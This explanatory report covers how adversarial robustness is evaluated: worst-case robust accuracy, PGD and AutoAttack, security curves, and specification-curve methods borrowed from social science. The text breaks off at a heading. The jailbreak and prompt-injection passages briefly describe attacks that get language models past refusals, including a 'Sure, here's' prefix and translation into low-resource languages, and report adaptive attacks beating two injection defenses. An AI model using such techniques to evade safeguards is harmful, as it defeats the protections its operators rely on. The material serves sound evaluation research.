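# Security curves and multiverse-style reporting of adversarial robustness

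## What does a robust accuracy figure measure, and which choices lie behind it?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and a method meant to withstand them a defense. Papers usually summarize how well a defense works with one percentage, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input within a stated limit. That percentage depends on the attack as well as the model, and the people who built the defense often choose the attack.

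### One image and one limit

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the model receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to between 0 and 1. An attacker takes a picture of a cat that the model labels correctly and slightly raises some numbers and lowers others until the model labels it "dog", though a person still sees a cat.

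A norm measures how much an attacker has changed an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. With ℓ∞ and ε = 8/255, the attacker may shift every color value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

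The choice of norm affects which changes to an image are allowed. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for these images. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a model f, the robust accuracy at ε is

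RA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ of size at most ε.

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure because it requires the model to be correct for every allowed δ. One successful δ makes an input count as an error, however many others fail. Since δ can be zero, an input that the model already gets wrong also counts as an error.

An ordinary network does very badly by this standard. In tables from the public leaderboard RobustBench, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a CIFAR-10 model with no defense classifies 94.78% of unperturbed images correctly and 0.00% at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. The top model in the same table classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly and 73.71% at that perturbation size.

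### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Calculating exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) explain in *RobustBench*. For the usual norms it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches for one harmful δ per input. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It calculates which small change to each color value would most increase the model's error, takes a short step in that direction, and moves the result back inside the limit if it has gone outside. It repeats this for a set number of steps, sometimes from several random starting points, called restarts.

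If the attack finds a misclassified image within the limit, the input is certainly breakable, and anyone can check the result. If the attack finds nothing, there may be no harmful δ, or the search may have missed it. Missed attacks can only make robust accuracy look higher than it is, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high figure may come from "a strong defense or simply a weak attack". Certified methods give a lower bound by proving for some inputs that no harmful δ exists, but according to Croce and colleagues they often badly underestimate robust accuracy.

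*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popularity of the term "robust accuracy" to work that defined it as accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps. The term is therefore used both for the quantity researchers want to know and for the accuracy they can measure under a particular attack.

The bound is much looser in some evaluations than in others. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scores 51.31% at 8/255 under PGD-50, a 50-step attack, and 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks. Croce and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a model scored 18.50% on their standard evaluation. When they ran Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients, with 30 restarts instead of one, the same model's score fell to 7.40%.

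Some defenses keep an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing them. PGD, for instance, relies on gradients, which indicate how to change an input to raise the model's error, and a defense can make those gradients useless. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, discuss this effect, called gradient masking, as a typical reason why off-the-shelf attacks fail. They consider an evaluation worth little unless it includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) supports this view with a count of over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Some papers now include a warning about their own results. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 68.25% robust accuracy at 8/255 against a PGD attack that ignores the defense, and labels such results an upper bound.

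### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

Language models have no single correct label to protect, so their evaluators count successful attacks. Suppose that a company has trained a chatbot to decline requests for insulting letters. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing the request, or of changing the model's settings, that gets the chatbot to comply anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the simple example of adding a line that asks the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". A judge, which may be a person, a second language model, or a plain search for phrases of refusal, then decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that the judge marks as successes, and a lower rate is better for a defense.

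Weak attacks also make defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, look more robust than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two such defenses. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The ready-made attacks of a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

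The one-sided bound no longer holds, however. Whether an image model's label has changed is a matter of fact, but a judge can be wrong in either direction, and a lenient one will push the ASR above the true rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The ASR was 96.0% when the judge was a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when it was a language model with written scoring instructions. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

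When language models serve as judges, the result still depends on which model is chosen. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five language models rated the same 6,840 attempts. One labeled 20.0% of them harmful, while the other four labeled between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. Agreement among judges is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the majority has the right idea of harm.

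### The choices, and who makes them

An attack setting is one combination of attack method, parameters, budget and success test. A reported robust accuracy figure depends on the attack setting, the limit on the attacker and the test cases.

| Choice | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Norm and ε | Permitted changes to the prompt or the model's settings |
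| Attack method | PGD, Square Attack, an adaptive attack | Added phrases, translation, rewording by another model |
| Effort | Steps and restarts | Attempts per request, rounds of rewording |
| Test for success | The label is wrong | The judge's decision |
| Test cases | Which images, and how many | Which requests, and how many |

Researchers choose the value of ε largely by custom. Croce and colleagues say the established values are small enough not to change an image's true label. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reasons for them. One possible test, at least for one kind of image, is whether people can see the change. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read marked ballots, changes were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255.

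Authors may have a good reason to choose a weaker attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many kinds of image models, and nearly all those without adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) fell below 10% accuracy under the strongest standard attacks. This left little difference to compare, so the study used milder attacks for its main results. Readers would still be misled if they took those results as a measure of worst-case robustness.

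An attacker's effort can change a robust accuracy figure even when the attack is no better. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a jailbreak works on 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

A model's failure rate under attack also depends on which images are counted. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, but not all, count an adversarial example only if the model classified the original input correctly. One RobustBench model classifies 89.69% of images correctly without an attack and 59.53% under attack. Its failure rate under attack is 40.5% across all images, or 33.6% across those it classified correctly before the attack.

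In a paper that proposes a defense, the authors normally make all these choices. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as possible to show that the finished defense does not work, which is difficult after months spent building it. Even authors acting in good faith can test a defense too weakly, because the default parameters of existing attacks suit the older defenses they were tested on and may do poorly against a new one. Jailbreak papers often propose an attack instead, and the temptation is then to overstate its success by using a generous judge and allowing many attempts.

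### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Image researchers responded by standardizing several of these choices. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and maximize different measures of the model's error. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and Square Attack. The attacks run one after another, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

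The documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces includes a small run with only the two PGD versions, on 50 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack. One version caused it to misclassify 19 of these. The other was then run on the remaining 27 and caused one more error, leaving 26 of 50 correct, or 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same 50 images had left 58%. On the leaderboard, this model scores 59.53% under all four attacks. That score is higher despite the harsher evaluation because 50 images are too few for a reliable estimate.

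RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, fixes ε for each norm and dataset: 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Its maintainers run the evaluation independently of each defense's authors, and Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for almost all the models. The maintainers accept only defenses that standard attacks can test fairly, which excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem for every input.

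RobustBench and AutoAttack were still the common reference in 2026. Scionis and colleagues criticize RobustBench but treat it as the leading example of current practice, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. RobustBench's contents have aged somewhat, as the newest entries in the reproduced tables of downloadable models date from 2024.

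Using a shared attack makes robust accuracy figures easier to compare, but they are still upper bounds. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded against that defense 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. For this reason, the maintainers of RobustBench invite outside adaptive evaluations and treat them as a complement to AutoAttack. The software also gives a warning when its own result looks unreliable.

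Robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard still depends on ε. The leaderboard fixes one value for everyone, so it reports a single point on a security curve, which plots robust accuracy against perturbation size. Reporting a single point was common when RobustBench began. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020. Twelve gave results for one threshold, five for several, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five analyzed randomized smoothing, a defense that produces a guaranteed radius for each input and so yields results for a range of thresholds with little extra work.

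That count is now dated, and it was small. More recent papers describe the habit of testing at a single ε without counting how common it is. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at four values of ε and contrasts this with "many existing works" that use one, typically 8/255. Scionis and colleagues criticize the benchmarks of 2026 for the same habit.

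## What do specification curves and multiverse analyses do, and how do they carry over to attacks?

Psychologists and economists have a similar problem with reporting a single figure. To find out whether one thing affects another, a researcher must decide which people to leave out of the data, how to sort their answers into categories, and which statistical model to use. Several options may be defensible at each step, but most papers give the result for only one combination, and other combinations can lead to a different conclusion. Of the reanalyses of social and behavioral research in *Investigating the analytical robustness* (2026), 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

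Over the past decade, some social scientists have run every defensible combination of analysis choices and reported all the results. They call a finding robust if it holds across these changes in analysis, a sense of the word that doesn't involve adversaries. Evaluators of machine learning defenses can still use most of the procedure, but they need to summarize the results differently.

### Multiverse analysis

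A multiverse analysis takes one set of raw data, prepares it in every reasonable way, and runs the same statistical test on each resulting dataset. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with data from two published studies of women's menstrual cycles. In the first study, with 275 women, single women reported being less religious on fertile days than on other days, and women in relationships reported being more religious. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was 0.012. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

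The original researchers had counted days 7 to 14 of the cycle as fertile. In other papers, members of the same group had used days 6 to 14, 8 to 14, or 9 to 17. Steegen and colleagues listed five such definitions of fertile and infertile days, two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to sort women into single and committed, three rules on irregular cycles, and two rules on women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty are inconsistent because they use one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their cycles, so 120 remain.

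The effect on religiosity was significant in 7 of the 120 datasets. The second study had 502 women and 210 possible datasets, and the same effect was significant in 88 of those datasets (42%).

Steegen and colleagues also arranged the p-values in a grid with the choices along its edges, so that readers could see which choices mattered. Much depended on how women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. In the second study, an effect on social and political attitudes was nearly always significant if these women counted as single, and never if they counted as in a relationship. A clearer question about relationships would have removed this choice and cut the number of datasets to 40 in the first study and 70 in the second.

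The method does not give an overall conclusion, and a count like 7 significant results in 120 analyses is hard to interpret. If there were no real effect, about 5% of the analyses, or 6 in 120, would be significant on average. But the 120 datasets contain mostly the same women, so their results are correlated, and chance alone could produce no significant results or many. A test of the whole set has to account for this overlap.

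### The three steps of a specification curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015 working paper; revised version published 2020) provided such a test. A specification is one complete way of analyzing the data, including the choice of statistical model.

The first step is to list the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid, and do not duplicate one another. For instance, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are so similar that only one belongs on the list. Researchers leave out analyses they consider wrong, and since they disagree about which are wrong, their lists will differ.

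The second step is to run every specification and plot the estimates from smallest to largest. Rows of marks below the curve show which choices produced each estimate, so a reader can see what a cluster of unusual results has in common. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) varies this design by plotting each estimate as a ratio to the published one and marking only the three choices that most often overturned the published result.

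The third step tests all the results jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated it on a 2014 paper reporting that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Four published critiques had each proposed a different way to analyze the data, and the effect disappeared in each case.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which type of regression to use, whether femininity should matter by itself or only in combination with a storm's severity, and which other variables to control for. The original paper had left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416). The supplement to the 2020 version, *Specification curve analysis*, lists six options for which storms to include, from keeping every storm to dropping five.

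The list in the working paper had 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to twelve more, with a median of 1.63 more. Nearly all the estimates, 1,704 of them, had the sign the original authors predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant, so both believers in the effect and skeptics could find support in the results.

### How the joint test works

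To judge these counts, one needs to know what they would look like if names had no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues worked this out by shuffling:

1. They took the column of hurricane names and reassigned the names to storms at random. Everything else in the data stayed the same, including the deaths, damage and dates.
2. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, in which any link between names and deaths could only be a coincidence.
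3. They recorded the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that were also significant.
4. They repeated this 500 times and compared the real data with the 500 shuffled datasets.

Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 gave at least 37 significant results, so the p-value for that count is 0.85. The p-value for the agreement in sign is 0.156, because many of the specifications are similar and shuffled data also tend to give estimates that mostly share a sign. The p-value for the median estimate is 0.459. Chance alone could easily produce each of these results.

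The test allows for overlap because each shuffled dataset goes through the same overlapping specifications as the real one. It assumes that any hurricane could have received any name, which is only roughly true because naming practice changed in 1979. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues use a related resampling technique, the bootstrap.

The joint test can also compensate for faults in individual specifications. The 2020 supplement includes a simulation with no real effect, in which five regressions made a wrong assumption about the data. Each regression gave a significant result more than 40% of the time. The joint test on all five did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended false positive rate.

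The method can also support a finding. In a field experiment on hiring, researchers had sent employers fictitious résumés, some under distinctively Black names. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications on the data. The median estimate was 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks for Black names, and 85 of the 90 estimates were significant. Fewer than 1 in 500 shuffled datasets would be expected to produce results as strong. The experiment's second claim, that Black applicants gained less from a better résumé, had weaker support. Only 13 of the 90 estimates were significant, and one of the three joint tests had a p-value below 0.05.

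Both methods are still in use, and *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) treats "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term for them. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) draws specification curves for 960 combinations of decisions, including whether to process the text with a language model or an older kind of classifier. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) applies a new method to the hurricane data, which have become a standard example.

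### Multiverse analysis in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also make many choices that can affect their conclusions, such as how long to train a model and how large a step to take at each update. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) suggested reporting results for all reasonable values of these settings, called hyperparameters. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) put this into practice.

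They could not run every combination, because many hyperparameters vary continuously and each combination requires training a network. They therefore defined a range for each choice, trained networks at a sample of points, and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untried points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They used it to pick the next points that would most reduce the total uncertainty, and repeated the process.

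Their first case study concerned two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. In an earlier paper, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum had given better results than the popular optimizer Adam. In two replications, the advantage disappeared after researchers tuned a small constant in Adam's formula that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues varied this constant and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for one type of network on CIFAR-10.

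SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and at the very top of the range, although the estimates there were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two optimizers, and Adam's constant for almost none. A researcher could therefore make either optimizer look better by choosing the learning rate, and at a well-chosen learning rate the optimizer may make little difference.

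The second case study was about batch size, the number of training examples that a network processes before each update. Several papers had reported that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192 and also varied the learning rate, using three network designs and three image datasets. They did 224 training runs and analyzed the 100 that reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data.

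Bell and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for large batches after allowing for the learning rate. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on new images held steady as batches grew, provided that the learning rate grew too. The evidence is limited, however. On the third dataset, no network that met the training threshold got more than 1% of new images right, so the conclusion depends on two closely related datasets. The formal test favored a joint effect of batch size and learning rate over separate effects by less than two to one, or about three to one without the third dataset.

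The whole project took 1,138 GPU hours and cost roughly $775. Later researchers have extended the approach beyond accuracy. For example, *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024) compares how models trained with different choices represent the same data internally.

### From specifications to attack settings

In an evaluation of a defense, the model and the test images take the place of the raw data, and each attack setting is one way of analyzing them.

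| Specification curve | Attack grid |
|---|---|
| One effect in one dataset | Robust accuracy of one model at one norm and ε |
| Specification | Attack setting |
| Estimate | Measured robust accuracy |
| Valid: fits the theory and the data | Valid: stays within ε and attacks the complete defense |
| Not redundant: gives a meaningfully different analysis | Not redundant: searches in a meaningfully different way |
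| Estimates in order, with choices marked below | Robust accuracies in order, with attack choices marked below |
| Joint test against "no effect" | No direct counterpart |
| Median estimate | Pooled worst case |

The norm and ε stay fixed within a grid because they are part of the question. Simonsohn and colleagues similarly vary arbitrary ways of carrying out a test but not the theory behind it. An evaluator who wants several values of ε can rerun the whole grid at each one.

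Redundancy is as common among attacks as among regressions. Carlini and colleagues point out that the Basic Iterative Method, an older attack, is nearly identical to PGD but lacks its random first step. Running both is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack. They recommend a short table of diverse attacks, each tuned to the defense, over a massive table of similar, unadapted ones. Opinion on multiverse analysis has moved in the same direction. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* cites recent work in which a smaller set of analyses well-grounded in theory was often clearer than a huge one.

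The joint test does not carry over to attacks because there is no hypothesis of "no effect" to reject. If an attack makes the model misclassify an image, that proves the model is vulnerable on that image, so shuffling the data is not needed to rule out coincidence. The selection of test images still introduces sampling error, which depends on the sample size.

The method of Bell and colleagues would also need a different aim. They explored the whole space instead of searching for the best result because they wanted to know how conclusions vary. Someone measuring worst-case robustness wants the most damaging attack and should use most of the computing budget to search for it.

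### Why the median stops being useful

All 1,728 hurricane specifications estimate much the same quantity, the extra deaths due to a feminine name, and each estimate may be too high or too low. If the errors go in both directions, the median is a sensible guess at the truth. *IPMAN* (2026), however, reports that scholars tend to be more interested in the specifications behind the estimates than in the estimates themselves. Even so, the median estimates the quantity the researchers asked about.

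An attack can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, so each value in the grid is an upper bound and the lowest is closest to the truth. The median mainly reflects how strong the typical attack on the list was.

Different attacks may break different images, so the pooled worst case is a better measure than the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It counts an image as broken if any attack in the grid breaks it. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack, and an evaluator runs three attacks.

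| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 90% |
| Pooled worst case | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

The median and lowest robust accuracy are both 60%, but six of the ten images are breakable, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

The evaluator then adds two attacks, D and E, which break only image 1. The five robust accuracies are now 60, 60, 90, 90 and 90%, so the median rises to 90%, while the pooled worst case stays at 40%. The model has not changed, and the evaluator has learned nothing new about it, but a reader who saw only the median would think it much more robust than before. Someone who wanted to make a defense look better could add weak attacks on purpose.

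An attack that looks weak on its own can still be valuable if it breaks an image that the other attacks miss. If a sixth attack broke only image 7, its own robust accuracy would be 90%, the same as for C, D and E. The median would stay at 90%, but the pooled worst case would fall to 30%.

In symbols, let c(i, a) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. For n images,

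pooled worst case = (1/n) × the sum over all images i of the smallest c(i, a) across the attacks,

and for any grid of valid attacks,

true robust accuracy ≤ pooled worst case ≤ lowest single robust accuracy ≤ median robust accuracy.

The gap between the pooled figure and the lowest single one can be very large in principle. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, imagines n attacks on n images, each of which breaks a different image. When n is large, each attack's success rate of 1/n is close to zero, but together the attacks break every image. He calls the pooling of attacks "attack bundling" and argues that papers should use it to measure a defense's strength. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting image by image, but note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the pooled result.

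The case for pooling depends on what an attacker can do. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values in a multiverse as a rough summary, which they interpret as the p-value of a study whose choices were drawn at random from the reasonable ones. An average over attacks would likewise describe an attacker who picks a method at random, but Goodfellow objects that real attackers will pick whichever works best. He allows that an attacker who has little time, or who cannot test attacks before using one, may be unable to try several on the same input, in which case pooling would exaggerate the danger.

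### What the individual results are still good for

Separate results for each attack can reveal faults in the evaluation, much as the marks below a specification curve reveal which choices matter. Carlini and colleagues give several such checks. A gradient-based attack has more information than a gradient-free one, so if the gradient-free attack breaks many images that the gradient-based one missed, the defense is probably masking its gradients. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack succeed more often, the original number was too small. Goodfellow would put such comparisons in a separate graph and use only the pooled result to argue that a defense is strong, because a row of high figures from weak attacks can mislead readers.

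Pooling is riskier for language models because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time. With one attack setting, this adds at most two percentage points to the attack success rate. With 50 settings, a request that none of them can break has a 64% chance of being marked as broken at least once, because 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a pooled measure for jailbreaks, alongside one that compares the best setting with the average. An evaluator who pools many settings needs a judge with a much lower rate of false successes than a single setting requires, or has to check the pooled successes by hand.

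## How is a curve of accuracy against perturbation size made and read?

A security curve shows how a model's robust accuracy falls as the perturbation size ε grows from zero to a size no model could withstand, whereas an attack grid describes the model at a single ε. An early example of a security curve concerns spam filters.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested filters that give every word a weight and treat an email as spam if its words' weights add up to a high enough total. A spammer who knows the weights can misspell words that count against an email or insert words that count in its favor. Since the total is a plain sum, the best attack with a limit of ten words is to make the ten changes that lower the total most. Biggio and colleagues could therefore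 calculate the effect of the strongest possible attack exactly, which is rarely feasible for a neural network.

Eight spam filters were trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates and reached zero once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. One filter was clearly ahead at every limit on the number of changed words, but a designer who tested only on unaltered emails would have had no reason to choose it.

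In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommended the same kind of plot for machine learning in general and called it a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis can be any measure of the attacker's strength, such as the number of harmful examples added to the training data. Carlini and colleagues (2019) listed the lack of a curve among the flaws that can completely invalidate a claim of robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) formally defined the curve for any classifier and norm. They plot the error rate instead of accuracy, so their curves rise with ε.

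### One distance per image

For each input i, let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, with dᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. Then

RA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i with dᵢ > ε.

This is the same robust accuracy as before, because a model is correct on an input for every change of size up to ε exactly when the smallest harmful change is larger than ε. In this form, each input contributes one number, the size of its smallest harmful change, and those numbers determine the whole curve.

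Suppose that ten images have smallest distances of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255.

| ε (in units of 1/255) | Distances greater than ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 | 90% |
| 4 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 | 50% |
| 8 | 9, 12 | 20% |
| 12 | none | 0% |

The image with a distance of 8 counts as broken at ε = 8, because the attacker may make changes up to and including the limit.

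The full curve is a staircase that drops by ten percentage points at each distance, except at 2, where two images share a distance and it drops by twenty. A steep stretch means that many images have their smallest harmful change near that ε, and a flat one, such as between 3 and 5, means that none do. The area under the staircase is 4.8, which is also the mean of the ten distances. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance when a single number is needed for an attack with no limit on perturbation size. The usual single number, 20% accuracy at 8/255, doesn't show whether the eight broken images needed changes of 1/255 or 7/255.

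Each curve measures perturbation size in one norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally. For other models, the shape can change too. In one of their examples, every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a curved boundary between two classes. The model's ℓ2 accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a single ε, but its ℓ∞ accuracy falls in several steps.

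### Two ways to compute the curve

A minimum-norm attack searches for dᵢ directly. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), takes gradient steps inside a limit, as PGD does, but tightens the limit after a success to look for a smaller change and loosens it after a failure. One run gives a distance for every image, and the evaluator sorts these distances to read off the accuracy at any ε.

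The attack can miss the smallest harmful change and return a larger one, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true accuracy, like any other result from an attack. A miss raises the curve only between the true distance and the returned one. If the attack returns 10 for the image whose true distance is 6, measured accuracy is ten points too high from ε = 6 until just below 10. At ε = 8, it would be 30% instead of 20%.

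The alternative is to run a fixed-ε attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack, at several values of ε. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* to test whether networks with more parameters are easier to fool, because earlier studies disagreed. They trained a network in ten sizes, ran PGD against each at a series of perturbation sizes, and plotted the error rates. The larger networks were more robust. In *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, Šircelj and Skočaj vary an attack's other settings as well as ε and take the lower edge of the resulting points as the worst case.

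Accuracy is measured at only some values of ε, and the usual practice of joining the points with straight lines can mislead. Suppose someone measures the ten images only at ε = 0, 4, 8 and 12. The line gives 70% at ε = 2, where the true figure is 60%, and 27.5% at ε = 7, where the true figure is 30%. The second error is more troubling because the line is no longer an upper bound there, even though every measured point is. It is safer to extend each measured value to the right until the next one, since true accuracy cannot rise in between.

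Grids also tend to take more computation. Scionis and colleagues measure computation in queries, where each query is one forward or backward pass through the model. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, they ran it at ten values of ε for each model. At the standard ℓ∞ value, AutoAttack needed about 4,500 queries per image on a model with 45.2% robust accuracy. Most queries go to images that the attack fails to break, so ten points with an average robust accuracy of 45% would take roughly 45,000 queries per image. The largest set of minimum-norm attacks they assembled covers the whole curve with 12,000.

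A fixed-ε attack is optimized for a single limit, which can make it slightly stronger there. Across 13 models at the standard ℓ∞ value, robust accuracy was on average 0.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under the 12,000-query set, which means AutoAttack was slightly stronger. At the standard ℓ2 value, robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher under AutoAttack, which means it was weaker. A fixed-ε attack may still be preferable when only one ε matters, but the minimum-norm method is usually the better trade-off for a whole curve.

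An image that breaks at one ε is also breakable at every larger one, so evaluators can save computation on a grid by leaving that image out of runs at larger ε. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on ε for each image, which turns a fixed-ε attack into a way of estimating dᵢ. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure. It allows ten of these search steps within 2,000 queries, or about 200 queries each, and attacks this short may miss changes that longer ones would find.

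### What should the curve look like?

Any change an attacker may make at one ε is also allowed at every larger ε, so true robust accuracy never rises as ε grows. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if a measured curve does rise, the attack is probably flawed. Suppose PGD leaves 40% of images correctly classified at 8/255 and 45% at 10/255. It must have missed changes at 10/255 that it found at 8/255.

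This check works only if the evaluator attacks every image afresh at each ε. A curve made by sorting distances always falls, however bad the attack, and so does one made from a grid that skips images already broken at a smaller ε. Both shortcuts save computation but hide this fault.

Accuracy can also rise with perturbation size when nothing is wrong with the attack. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) tests a defense that can decline to classify a suspicious image. A rejection counts as an error if the image is unaltered and as a correct response if an attacker has altered it, so accuracy can jump just after ε = 0.

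At the other end of the curve, accuracy should fall to zero. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image solid gray, because no color value is more than 0.5 from the middle of its range. The model must give all these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right about at most 10% of them. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, and every attack should succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to extend the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%.

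A curve that levels off above zero suggests a failing attack. If the attack in the worked example never found a harmful change for the images at 8, 9 and 12, the measured curve would be correct below 8 but stay at 30% for all larger sizes. The flat stretch between 3 and 5 is not a sign of failure, because accuracy falls again after it. Sotgiu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from such a plateau and add that an evaluation should show the perturbation size at which a defense fails, instead of listing attacks that it withstands.

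Finding the cause of a plateau takes further tests. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six causes and an automatic test for each. In one, the search stalls in a region where small steps hardly affect the model's error. The test for this is to remove the limit on perturbation size and see whether the attack still fails. Another cause is a programming mistake. In the four most widely used software libraries for such attacks, PGD returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A third is running the attack for too few steps, as in two published evaluations that ran PGD for only 7 and 10 steps.

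### A bend at the training threshold

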